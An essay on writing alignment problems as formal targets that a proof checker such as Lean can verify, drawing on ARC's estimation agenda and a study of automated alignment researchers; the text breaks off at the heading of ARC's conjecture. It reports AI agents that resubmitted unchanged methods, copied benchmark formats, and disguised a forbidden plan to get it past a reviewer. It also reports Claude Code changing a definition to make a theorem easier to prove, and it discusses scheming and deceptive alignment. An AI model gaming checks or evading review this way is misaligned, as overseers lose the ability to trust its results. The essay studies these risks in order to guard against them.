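# Stating alignment problems so that machines can check the solutions

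## What a machine-checkable alignment target is

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. This is difficult partly because developers train large language models rather than program their behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the outputs score well, and the finished model can act as if it had goals that nobody chose and nobody can read off the weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, warns that powerful models could do harm if they were trying to manipulate and deceive people. It defines "intent alignment" as the goal of training them to be helpful and honest instead. Everyday failures include sycophancy, where a chatbot drops a correct answer because the user disagrees, and reward hacking, where a system exploits the test to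 score well without doing the task.

An automated alignment researcher is an AI system that does alignment research with little human help. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues for building one mainly because safety work will probably come too late if it waits for a small number of human experts while AI labour speeds up the development of more capable AI. But someone still has to tell good research from bad, and a person reading thousands of plausible machine-written papers will make mistakes. This is why there is interest in formal targets. A formal target is an alignment subproblem that people state so precisely that a program can decide whether a submitted solution meets it.

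### Researchers scored by benchmarks

Automation already makes some progress with a weaker kind of check. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026), working with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They built automated researchers out of Claude Opus 4.8 and had them retrain small open-weight language models, each with a known fault. The ten faults included deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, proposed a training method, and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any result. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, sent the weights to a separate evaluator, and started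 again.

The evaluator ran three to five public benchmarks for the fault. For each one it computed the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score, and a perfect score is 1. The agents' objective was the geometric mean of the fractions of this gap closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores 0, while an ordinary average would give it 40%.

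On all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison was uneven because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards.

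None of this involved a proof. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the version on Anthropic's blog, says that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human," decides whether a fix works. The paper refers more cautiously to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations". That wording is better, because a language model grades some of the benchmarks and even the rule-based checks can miss declines in ability. The evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but with 200 test prompts it could only detect a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points on IFEval, a test of following instructions. All ten winning methods lowered IFEval scores, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, and all ten passed.

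The agents also exploited noise. Of 1,601 methods, the team flagged 39 as cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it built training data that copied a benchmark's format, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result, though Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection. Resubmitting a proof to a proof checker would gain nothing, because the checker returns the same verdict every time.

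### Work that neither experiment nor proof can check

Chen and colleagues chose their ten faults because benchmarks for them already existed. Much of alignment research has no such benchmarks. Bowkis and Buhl (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call the difficult tasks in this research "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks with no clear criteria for success, on which human judgement is systematically wrong. They expect using AI agents as researchers to make this worse. Training an agent against human reviewers removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Copies of one model are also likely to share their errors, so a second opinion from another copy is worth less than one from another person.

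Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work has a single number to improve, as when engineers reduce a model's prediction error. Most natural science has no such number, but scientists have a good record of reaching agreement, which he credits to experiments that expose bad ideas and to the formal methods of mathematics and logic. He calls the remaining work conceptual research. Neither experiments nor formal methods help much when somebody has to judge it, so people can only think about it and argue. His standard examples are philosophy and futurism. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it does not count as conceptual research in his sense, because the definition depends only on how work can be checked and physicists could test relativity by prediction and mathematics.

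This is the basis for his argument about which research to automate first. If people can tell whether an AI system does a task well, they can train it on that signal, or at least keep adjusting it until it improves. People can judge experimental and mathematical work, but the persistent disagreements in philosophy suggest that they would struggle to judge conceptual work. So checkable research is the safest to automate first, and a large supply of it can then be used to develop better ways of judging the rest. For instance, automated researchers could run thousands of trials in which a judge who does not know the answer to a question listens to AI systems argue about it, and record which formats lead the judge to the truth.

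Carlsmith puts most of his hope in the experimental half of this. He regards formal methods as less central to present-day alignment work, and his examples of promising research are nearly all experiments. The case for proof is stronger if AI systems might be scheming, meaning secretly working against the people overseeing them. An employer who trusts a programmer's intentions only has to look for honest bugs, but one who suspects sabotage has to judge the code without relying on that trust. Carlsmith thinks that getting good research out of a scheming AI would similarly probably require strong ways of evaluating the output alone. A machine-checked proof comes about as close to that as anything can, because whether it passes the check does not depend on who wrote it or why. It offers no protection against an AI system that finds a proof and withholds it, which Carlsmith also raises as a possibility.

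His list of conceptual work includes broad arguments about AI risk, but also several attempts to turn alignment concepts into mathematics, such as formal definitions of agency and of defence against backdoors (hidden triggers that switch a model's behaviour). This is a complication for anyone who wants formal targets, because checking a proof is mechanical, but people can choose the definition it is about only by thinking and arguing. *formalizing mathematical ai safety research in lean*, a mathematician's funding proposal on the grant platform Manifund, concedes that, in its author's view, theoretical AI safety is currently shorter of good definitions and conjectures than of proofs. Alignment research with a formal target still needs human judgement, but the judgement is concentrated in the statement of the problem, where people can take their time over it.

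### One small theorem in a proof assistant

A proof assistant is software for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language and checking them. Lean matters most here. In *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, its chief architect, de Moura (2026), demonstrated it on the fact from school arithmetic that the square of an odd number is odd. The definition and the claim take two lines in Lean.

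```
def IsOdd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
theorem odd_square (n : Nat) (h : IsOdd n) : IsOdd (n * n) := sorry
```

The first line defines a natural number n as odd if n equals 2k + 1 for some k. The second line is the claim that if n is odd, so is n times n. The word "sorry" is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

To replace it, a person or a program has to produce the number that the definition requires. Since n is odd, it equals 2k + 1 for some k. Its square is 4k² + 4k + 1, which is 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, so the required number is 2k² + 2k. In practice the author types short commands, called tactics, and Lean turns them into a complete formal proof. The kernel, a small program, then checks that proof and alone decides whether to accept it. De Moura also showed a failed proof that 3 is odd, in which 2 is given as the number k. The kernel computes that 2 × 2 + 1 is 5 and rejects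 the proof.

The introduction to *Mathematics in Lean* describes a proof as an expression whose type is the statement it proves. Lean's kernel therefore only checks types, much as a compiler checks that a function meant to return a number does return one. According to the Lean reference manual, every tactic must produce something the kernel can check, so a bug in a tactic may waste time but cannot make a false theorem pass.

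Because of this division of labour, the length of a proof doesn't matter to the reader. The textbook's introduction sets two theorems side by side. One is 2 + 2 = 4, with a one-word proof. The other is Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2, with "sorry" where the proof should be. The two statements are about equally easy to read, but Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of the second runs past a hundred pages, and de Moura counts more than 50 contributors to the project that is putting a proof into Lean. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem holds can read the statement, look up the definitions it uses, and leave the proof to the kernel, even if an AI system wrote it and it is 200,000 lines long.

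In 2020 Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to machine-check one of his own theorems, about which he had "small lingering doubts." A team led by Johan Commelin did so with only minor corrections. De Moura says the team verified and even simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

The kernel does not check whether the statement and its definitions express what was intended. If a typo had left the "+ 1" out of the definition of IsOdd, the theorem would still be provable, because the square of an even number is even, and the kernel would accept the proof. The theorem would then be about even numbers, despite the name IsOdd. The difference between a formal statement and what its authors want is called the specification gap. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, separates the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what its statement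 means. For submissions that might be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs, it recommends a tool called Comparator. A trusted person writes the statement in one file, and Comparator checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement. People still have to judge whether the statement is the right one, and Lean files that misstate their source are common enough to need separate discussion.

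This is worthwhile only while the statement stays much shorter than the proof, a condition the Manifund proposal states explicitly. Under the proposal, a human would write the definitions and theorem statements by hand and AI systems would write most of the proofs, partly because the author had seen Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove.

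### Four kinds of formal target

Formal targets in alignment differ in what a solver hands in and what a program then checks.

A conjecture can be settled by a proof or a refutation, and a proof checker can check either one. ARC's matching sampling principle is a candidate. The summary of a talk called *Low probability estimation* describes it as the conjecture that an algorithm that exploits a neural network's structure can estimate anything about the network that random sampling can, at least as well. No program could check a solution to the conjecture in that wording, because "exploits the structure" has no formal definition yet, and most of the work is in writing one.

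A numerical problem with a scoring rule asks for an algorithm, and a program measures how well the algorithm does. In the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) runs with the contest platform AIcrowd, entrants try to improve on ARC's methods for estimating the behaviour of simple neural networks with random weights. As with the benchmarks in Anthropic's study, nobody proves anything. But the score here refers to a definite number, the average output of a given network over random inputs, whereas a benchmark for deception stands in for something that nobody has defined exactly. ARC hopes to watch structure form in a model during training and use it to estimate quantities that bear on safety, as one of its researchers explains in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*.

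A theorem can be about an oversight method, which is a procedure people use to supervise work they could not judge unaided. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. A theorem about debate might show that, under certain rules, a judge who can check only one step of the argument still reaches the right answer if the honest side plays as well as it can. The proof would cover the procedure as the theorem describes it. Carlsmith doubts how far such methods extend in practice. He does not expect a crowd of untrained workers to be able to evaluate new research in string theory, however the task is divided up and however many AI debates they hear. Someone who accepts the theorem would have to say which of its assumptions fails in his example.

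A specification is a mathematical description of what a system must or must not do, and the solver has to prove that a particular system satisfies it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* distinguishes specification, which defines a system's purpose, from verification, which assesses whether the system works as specified. A modest specification might require an image classifier to give a picture the same label after any change too small for a person to see. Jan Leike's 2022 *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* described proofs of this sort, for tiny networks, as the state of the art. Leike also sketched a far more ambitious specification, a formal theory of alignment precise enough for a theorem prover, in which people could state and prove the theorem "this system is fully aligned". He estimated that the theorem would take up at least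 175 gigabytes for a model with 175 billion weights. He was certain that the proof would be very hard, but he was much less sure how hard it would be to define "aligned", and said that his uncertainty about this spanned many more orders of magnitude.

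## Deciding which problems to state formally, and when

Most open problems in alignment are not ready to be stated formally, and writing a good statement takes scarce expert time. Four questions help sort the candidates.

A formal target is useful only if solving it would lead engineers to do something differently. A problem can be exact and difficult and still be useless to the people who train models. Theory has a poor record of changing what developers do. The exception people usually cite is muP, a set of rules for scaling a network's initial weights and learning rates with its size, which lets engineers tune settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one.

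One test of whether a problem can be stated formally is whether somebody can define every word in it. A clear idea can fail this test, as ARC found with its earlier main problem, eliciting latent knowledge. A visitor retells the standard example in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025). Someone trains a model to predict security camera footage, in order to prevent bank robberies, and a burglar tampers with the camera. The model may predict that the footage will look fine, even though it "knows" on some level that the footage no longer shows what is happening in the bank. The problem is to get the model to report this knowledge. A formal version would have to define "know" for a model, which is a large collection of numbers, and the visitor had trouble seeing even which experiments to run on current models.

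An exact definition does not guarantee that a program can check the answer. For example, the Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is defined exactly, as the length of the shortest program that outputs it. If somebody claims that a particular program is the shortest, a computer can run it and confirm the output, but no general method can rule out a shorter program. A formal problem that asked for the shortest description would therefore be useless as written. Researchers get around this by limiting how long the programs may run. That makes the question answerable in principle, though trying every shorter program can still take far too long.

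A formal problem statement has to rule out trivial answers. For example, if a problem asks for an algorithm that estimates a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does, random sampling itself is a valid answer. The statement therefore has to exclude sampling, as well as algorithms that amount to sampling without appearing to.

A problem is not worth stating if nobody would use its solution. If it depends on a word that nobody can define yet, it should wait until someone can. Uncheckable answers and trivial solutions are weaker reasons to drop a problem, because rewording it often fixes them.

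### How ready ARC's agenda is

In June 2026 Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described how ARC hopes to align a powerful model. While the model trains, ARC would watch for new structure in its weights and turn that structure into advice, which is extra information for an algorithm that estimates the model's behaviour. The algorithm would use this advice and a description of the inputs the model will meet to estimate something like the probability of a catastrophic failure. Developers would train the model further until that estimate was acceptably small. They would not need to observe a catastrophic failure in testing, where one might never occur.

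If this worked, it would change what developers do. It needs four ingredients, and Winer lists a fifth as optional. ARC has made much more progress in stating some of them than others.

ARC has made the most progress on the estimators. A mechanistic estimator predicts a network's behaviour from its weights, without assuming that the network will treat untested inputs like tested ones. ARC's best example is estimating the average output of a multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of neural network, when its inputs are drawn at random from a bell curve. Every term in this problem is defined, and a computer can get arbitrarily close to the right answer by sampling for long enough. ARC's algorithm reaches a given accuracy, averaged over random choices of the weights, with less computation than sampling needs. The broader conjecture, the matching sampling principle, covers every architecture,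 but ARC still has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

The narrower problems are ready for ARC to give to outside researchers. Winer suggests asking one academic to extend the work to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and another to think about Turing machines. If someone new to alignment can start work on a problem, that is a good practical sign that it is well stated. But solving these problems would have little immediate use. Nobody deploys a network with random weights, so even a perfect estimator for random networks would not change developers' work until the other ingredients were in place.

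Training puts structure into a network that an estimator built for random weights will miss, so the estimator needs advice about that structure. ARC currently guesses that the advice should be some kind of compressed description. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all of its weights, so a very short program describes it completely. But using that description would mean rerunning the training. The advice might therefore be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last.

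This is still a guess. Winer says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that a continued failure to find good small examples would be a "huge red flag". It also matters what information a target gives the solver. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one with realistic computing power can learn more from the code than its inputs and outputs already show. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm this well, a target that supplied only the finished weights might be impossible to meet. ARC's answer is to record structure as training creates it, and a formal target would have to include that record somehow.

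The problem of handling real data is closer to a formal statement than ARC's progress on it might suggest. The estimators assume inputs from a known distribution, but the inputs that matter are what people will type into a future chatbot, and developers only have examples of those. Some sampling is unavoidable, since nobody can deduce from first principles how often people ask for homework help. Winer accepts sampling the world's data because, unless someone has deliberately poisoned it, nothing has optimized it to look good, whereas training has optimized the model to look good and perhaps to fool people.

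His simplest case is a bell curve with a known variance of 1 and an unknown mean μ, and a model that squares its input. The quantity to estimate is μ² + 1. Running T samples through the model and averaging the results gives an expected squared error of (4μ² + 2)/T. Using the same samples to estimate μ, then squaring that estimate and adding 1, gives an expected squared error of 4μ²/T + 3/T². With μ = 1 and 100 samples, the first error is 0.06 and the second about 0.04. Both errors shrink at roughly the same rate as the samples increase, but the second method, which treats the model mechanistically, has the smaller error. Winer says that problems like this, including much harder ones, have recently become "bounded technical questions" that ARC has not got round to. They still require too much background for ARC to hand them to outsiders.

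Next, the system needs something to align to. Winer wants a well-defined mathematical function, however slow and impractical, that takes a model's outputs, or the resulting state of the world, and scores how good they are. He notes that no concise set of rules has ever captured morality well, and that current plans leave the question to the user's future self or to a model's guess about an idealized version of that self. A function of the right form is easy to write, such as the user's later rating, but a model could score well on it by manipulating the user. Winer treats the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good as a real technical problem. He calls this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda and expects that nobody will be able to test solutions for years.

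The optional ingredient, mechanistic anomaly detection, would show whether a model's output looks good for the right reasons. In the bank example, the camera could show a calm scene because the bank is quiet or because a burglar has tampered with the camera. A detector would flag the tampering because a different mechanism produced the picture. Winer thinks a working detector would cure both reward hacking and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to avoid correction. But he admits that nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and that he cannot begin to explain how it would work. ARC has mostly put it aside. A formal version would have to define "the right reasons", which looks about as difficult as defining what a model knows.

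When a problem can't be defined, ARC has tended to move to a nearby one that it can state. This has produced real mathematics, and the estimators are the part of the agenda most suited to automated researchers. But a solver could finish all the problems that ARC can state today without settling what a model should be aligned to.

### Kumar's case for hurrying

How much this matters depends on how long the world has to solve alignment. In May 2026 Yudhister Kumar argued that people working on alignment theory are about to get an unusually good opportunity and are not preparing for it.

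He forecasts that AI systems will be nearly superhuman at mathematics by the first quarter of 2027, meaning that an OpenAI model will prove almost any well-specified statement more efficiently than any person, except perhaps the single best expert on that problem. He also claims that AI is improving much faster at mathematics than at AI research. For comparison, he cites the forecasting group AI Futures, whose median dates are June 2028 for an automated coder and December 2028 for a superhuman AI researcher.

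If both claims hold, there will be a period when people's ability to verify and understand models rigorously grows faster than the models' ability to do AI research. It would last 15 to 21 months on those dates. Proofs would be easy to produce during that time, so good statements would be in short supply. Kumar thinks three things limit how much people can gain from this period: the infrastructure for producing specifications, the tools for getting good proofs and specifications out of AI models, and the number of institutions that can spend large sums usefully. As far as he knows, almost nobody is building anything that could turn more than $100 million of computing credits into mathematics that matters for safety.

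In his last step, he explains why the effort is worthwhile. If alignment turns out to be easy, ordinary training and testing may be enough. If it is hard, guarantees become more valuable, and proofs that are easy to produce make those guarantees easier to obtain.

The weakest step in the argument is from proving statements to understanding models. A system that can prove any well-specified statement helps people understand a model's behaviour only if they can turn their questions about that behaviour into such statements. Of ARC's five ingredients, only the estimators clearly allow this now. Kumar knows that the supply of statements is the constraint, but he assumes that money and tools can produce many more.

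### How fast AI mathematics has moved

The forecast about mathematics has held up well so far. In February 2026 a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have AI models answer ten research-level questions, which mathematicians had chosen because they were unlikely to appear in training data. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. The mathematician Daniel Litt wrote afterwards that the technology was very likely "bigger than the computer". His tone had changed since an earlier interview, Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, in which the interviewer noted that he often described the help he got from these systems as quite limited.

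AI systems have improved quickly on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) reports that the best model scored 37.5% in March 2026, up from around 10% a few months before. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026). The March and September scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI published a corrected set of 43 problems in between. The update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI, June 2026). Specialists wrote these problems to be exact and to have definite answers, so alignment targets written quickly may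 well contain errors too.

OpenAI went further on October 6, when it published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a release of 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. The Next Web (October 2026), in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, reported that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the results that nobody had formalized. So the method that formal targets rely on is already used on a large scale in ordinary mathematics, but the best prover may not be available to the people who write alignment targets.

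None of this shows that AI systems can choose good problems. Each Tier 4 problem has an answer that its authors already knew, and a program only has to compare the model's answer with it. Epoch AI also keeps a collection of unsolved problems. Its *About FrontierMath* says that a model that solved them all would have reached the research frontier in many areas "for a certain type of question", but that finding concrete constructions for well-defined questions is only part of research. Putera qualifies experts' praise for a proof by GPT-5.4 Pro, pointing out that mathematicians also invent the definitions and concepts that theorems are about.

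Kumar's other claim, that mathematics is pulling ahead of AI research, is less certain. In March, Africa estimated the reverse, that the automation of well-scoped mathematical work might lag behind that of empirical machine learning by six to twelve months. His reason was that the best models scored around 50% on the easier FrontierMath tiers, about the same as on SWE-bench Pro, a test of harder software engineering. The usual measurements of performance on long tasks, meanwhile, come from software. The September result has made that evidence about mathematics out of date, but experimental work has also moved quickly, as Chen and colleagues' agents showed. The founders of Resolution, a new alignment non-profit, think automated experiments became feasible in late 2025 and the advances in mathematical research came later.

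The two abilities may also be hard to separate, although Jacob Hilton of ARC argues for a long gap in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, written after AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He thinks that AI could be vastly superhuman at mathematics for several years while still doing worse than people at most office jobs. His reasons are that mathematical answers are easy to check, and that AI developers have historically needed relatively little research to reach superhuman performance in fields with a quick, automatic signal of success, such as board games. But Hilton deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. A reply to him argues that a system which is superhuman at everything easy to check would do a lot of coding and small-scale research, and so would probably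 accelerate AI development substantially. The undated *Prediction on mathematics and AI* goes further, predicting superhuman machine learning researchers soon after superhuman mathematicians, because mathematical ability would generalize and good theory would replace many experiments.

If they are right, Kumar's period of easily produced proofs could last only months, leaving little time to start writing statements once it has begun.

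### Whether there is anything worth proving

Kaarel, commenting on Kumar's argument, disputed its basic premise. Kaarel thinks there are currently almost no well-defined mathematical problems whose solutions would help much with the arrival of human-level AI. Turning a scientific or philosophical problem into a precise mathematical one is usually most of the work of solving it, which is why few precise problems have solutions that would excite a physicist or an economist. Nobody has a systematic method for doing this, and there may be none. Kaarel conceded that finding one pivotal problem and making it tractable would be enough.

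Kumar replied that making proofs easier to produce helps even when the formal statement leaves out part of the problem. String theorists could test sets of axioms far more easily, game theorists could work out the equilibria of many more games, and moral philosophers could quickly see what their theories imply. He compared this with cryptography, where experts have come to trust certain unproven assumptions by weighing proofs, failed attacks and intuition together. He placed software at the easy end of a range of difficulty, because programmers have long specified what a program should do, and the formal description of minds at the hard end. He wants to build infrastructure for the problems between them.

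This is a reasonable defence, but it changes what the proofs are for. Kumar expects many easily obtained theorems to show researchers which of their definitions behave badly, so he no longer needs a theorem that settles an alignment problem. A person would then have to draw conclusions from the theorems, which Kumar concedes is harder and less well understood than the mathematics. He also assumes that the AI system supplying the proofs is not scheming.

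Other commenters thought that most of the difficulty comes before anyone writes a formal statement. One, from the research group ACS, thought the bottleneck was turning concepts into mathematics, and another wanted better conceptual insight more than additional guarantees. The Lean proposal on Manifund takes the same view, even though it asks for money to formalize. Africa's evidence comes from a team that does and funds alignment research. The team states explicitly in three of its five research agendas that it has not found the right precise questions. One open question is whether to define a model's "persona" as a stable state that its behaviour returns to, as a hidden variable, or as a cluster in its internal activity. Each definition would lead to different theorems, and no proof could show which one captures what people are worried about.

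Kumar answered that the bottleneck differs from problem to problem. He agreed that some problems, such as whether a system would reliably converge on good moral views, are too far from a formal statement to be worth attempting yet. He thought others, like breaking a neural network down into circuits, were much closer. In a field that already has some theory, he expects people to learn quickly by formalizing an intuition, testing it and revising it. ARC's record supports both sides. Its estimators improved through this kind of repeated attempt, and Winer says progress on concrete problems has made the overall plan clearer. But work on mechanistic anomaly detection has not yet produced a first formal statement.

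A third group of objections concerned whether better theory would help safety more than capabilities. One commenter suggested that a full understanding of singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn, might lead to better training algorithms, and that results about a model's internal workings might reveal abilities to add as well as faults to remove. Kumar replied that theory has done very little for the development of deep learning in twenty years, with muP as the exception. The commenter answered that such results might not be useful *yet*. A further defence was that developers can improve capabilities by trying many things and keeping whatever works, but safety requires something that works every time, and trial and error is a poor way to find it.

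That difference shows that safety needs theory more, but not that safety gains more from a given theorem. ARC's own research could advance capabilities as well as safety, since an algorithm that estimates a model's average loss with less computation than running the model might also make training more efficient. Writing formal statements may have side effects too. Formal Conjectures is Google DeepMind's public collection of open problems stated in Lean, and *Scaling the mathematics open problem benchmark*, by one of its contributors, lists AI self-improvement among the effects of that work. Still, as Hilton notes, companies have strong commercial reasons to build mathematical AI whatever alignment researchers do. A few hundred extra statements about safety would add little to the training problems those companies already have, so deciding whether to publish a particular solution matters more.

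### Money and staff

Investors and philanthropists had put little into this kind of work when Kumar wrote. He named Convergent, which was setting up an organisation to produce specifications; Theorem, which works on formal verification; Fulcrum, which works on getting better results from models; and ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, which funds formal methods. He used an AI model to estimate the total funding at roughly $105 million to $145 million. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme provided $79 million of this, so more than half came from one public funder. The estimate is rough, but it supports his claim that the field is small.

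Resolution, originally launched as Sequent, would change this by itself. Its founders come from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a non-profit that applies singular learning theory to alignment. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads it. The founders aim to raise $100 million to $150 million at first and to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. They are preparing to raise at least ten times as much if they can show that many automated research projects work in parallel. Not all of the money will go into formal targets. Resolution intends to combine theory, including attempts to prove that oversight methods become safe under stated assumptions, with experiments, and it expects its AI systems to do mostly informal mathematics.

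Part of the case for one large organisation is that researchers in one area can pose problems for researchers in another. Work on ARC's kind of estimation has been producing conjectures in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, and specialists from elsewhere in that field may be able to settle them. Stating the conjectures precisely lets those specialists work on them without knowing why they matter. The founders also expect AI companies to withhold some of their best models from the public for long periods, and expect that outside researchers will need strong security to get access.

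More money may not produce more statements quickly. Kumar thinks talent and institutions are scarcer than capital. Resolution's founders agree that experienced researchers are in short supply and admit that their own hiring may make the shortage worse.

### Whether people should write targets now

AI systems will soon be able to draft hundreds of formal statements, which raises the question of whether people should spend their time writing them. Africa already finds models useful for suggesting twenty or so ways to formalize an idea, but thinks that choosing among them needs human judgement. He expects AI to make this work perhaps twice as productive, with no dramatic change within 18 months of March 2026. He says he would be proved wrong if somebody found a quick way to generate testable predictions from a formalization, because feedback would become much faster and AI systems could take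 over far more of the work. His evidence about mathematics became badly outdated within six months, so there is reason to doubt his 18-month forecast.

The Manifund proposal makes a different case for having people write the statements. It suggests stating conjectures now and solving them later with a great deal of AI computing power, and it recommends writing the statements by hand, partly for practice. According to the proposal, current AI systems are only slightly adversarial when they write definitions, but future ones may be worse. The kernel cannot catch a bad definition, so an AI system that wanted to undermine alignment research would do best to write bad definitions.

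Waiting to state a problem formally also delays finding mistakes in the statement. People found the errors in FrontierMath only after the problems were in use, and alignment statements will probably contain more errors, since their writers do not know the answers in advance. Such errors are easier to find when proofs take little effort to produce. If a model proves a conjecture in ten minutes by exploiting an empty definition, the writers learn that the statement is flawed and can fix it, but they need a first draft to test. Hilton imagines a machine that would, within a couple of hours, prove or refute anything a human mathematician could settle in ten years. Someone replied by asking how people would use it if each query cost a dollar. Today most alignment researchers would have very few questions ready to ask it.

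It makes sense to write formal targets now for problems that are already close to a formal statement, such as estimators for new architectures and the simpler questions about real data, and to give them to AI systems early so that the flaws show. But nobody can yet define mechanistic anomaly detection mathematically, so a formal version written this year would be mostly guesswork. It could also do harm if automated researchers spent a great deal of computing power on it because a program could check it.

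## Writing a conjecture and removing trivial solutions

ARC's plan rests on the belief that when a neural network does something remarkable, some structure inside the network explains it. Researchers disagree about this, and the claim is so vague that it is hard to make progress by arguing about it. ARC therefore tried to turn it into a mathematical statement that is either true or false. It rejected two drafts because they had trivial answers, so the conjecture is a useful example of how to formalize a claim step by step.

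### Gowers's principle

In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) asked why pure mathematicians are so confident about statements that nobody has proved. One of his examples is that π is a normal number, which means that every string of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as it would in a random sequence. Nobody has even ruled out that the digits are all 0s and 1s from some point on.

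Gowers himself argues that if the digits of pi were biased, there would have to be a reason, and nearly all the reasons he can imagine would make the bias obvious within the first million digits. Computers have now produced 62.8 trillion digits with no sign of bias. The claim that there would have to be a reason depends on what he calls the no-coincidence principle, that whenever "an apparently outrageous coincidence" occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

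The number e^(π√163), which looks like a counterexample, shows what he means by a reason. Its value is 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, which is within a million millionth of a whole number. This apparent coincidence has a reason, because number theorists can expand the value as a series that begins 640320³ + 744, and all the later terms are tiny.

A reason does not have to be a proof. Primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Number theorists understand why, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

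Gowers limited the principle to statements that are "natural" enough, and much of his paper is about what that means. A formal version has to replace a mathematician's sense of what is natural with a definite set of objects, a definite coincidence, and a test a computer can run to decide whether something counts as a reason.

### A coincidence in a reversible circuit

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published its version in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. That version is about circuits, partly because mathematicians can restate many claims, including Goldbach's conjecture about sums of two primes, as claims about circuits.

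A reversible circuit passes a string of bits through a series of gates. Each gate here replaces three bits with three bits, and different inputs to a gate always give different outputs. There are 8! = 40,320 such gates. Every gate can be undone, so the whole circuit can be too, and no two of its inputs share an output.

ARC's circuits act on 3n bits, each on its own wire. ARC suggests building a random circuit from n² layers. Each layer splits the wires at random into n groups of three and applies a randomly chosen gate to each group. With n = 10, the circuit has 30 wires, 100 layers and 1,000 gates.

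The coincidence is a property P(C), which holds for a circuit C if no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros.

To see how unlikely this is, suppose that a random circuit scrambles its inputs like a truly random permutation. With n = 10, the last 10 bits of the input have to be zeros and the other 20 are free, so there are 2^20 inputs to consider, or about a million. Each of them gives an output ending in 10 zeros with probability 1 in 1,024. On average about 1,024 inputs will do so, and the probability that none will is

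(1 − 1/1024)^(2^20) ≈ e^(−1024)

This is about 1 in 10^445. For general n the probability is roughly e^(−2^n).

There are more than 10^4,600 circuits with n = 10, so some of them should still satisfy P by chance. But as n increases, the probability that a circuit does so shrinks much faster than the number of circuits grows. With n = 20, the probability is about 1 in 10^455,000 and there are at most about 10^70,000 circuits, so we should not expect even one of them to satisfy P by chance.

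Circuits that satisfy P exist at every size, though. The simplest flips every bit, so an input ending in zeros gives an output ending in ones. In a less obvious example, the bit on one of the last n wires passes through the circuit unaffected by the other bits, so each gate on its path either keeps it or flips it. If the number of flips is odd and the bit ends up on one of the last n wires, a bit that starts as 0 ends as 1, so P holds.

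Somebody who knew about this wire could give a computer a proof by listing the wire's position after each layer. The computer would check one gate per layer and count the flips. With n = 10, that takes 100 quick checks instead of running the circuit on a million inputs. The check would almost never succeed on a random circuit of that size, because the probability that it has such a wire is only about 1 in 10^106.

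### The conjecture

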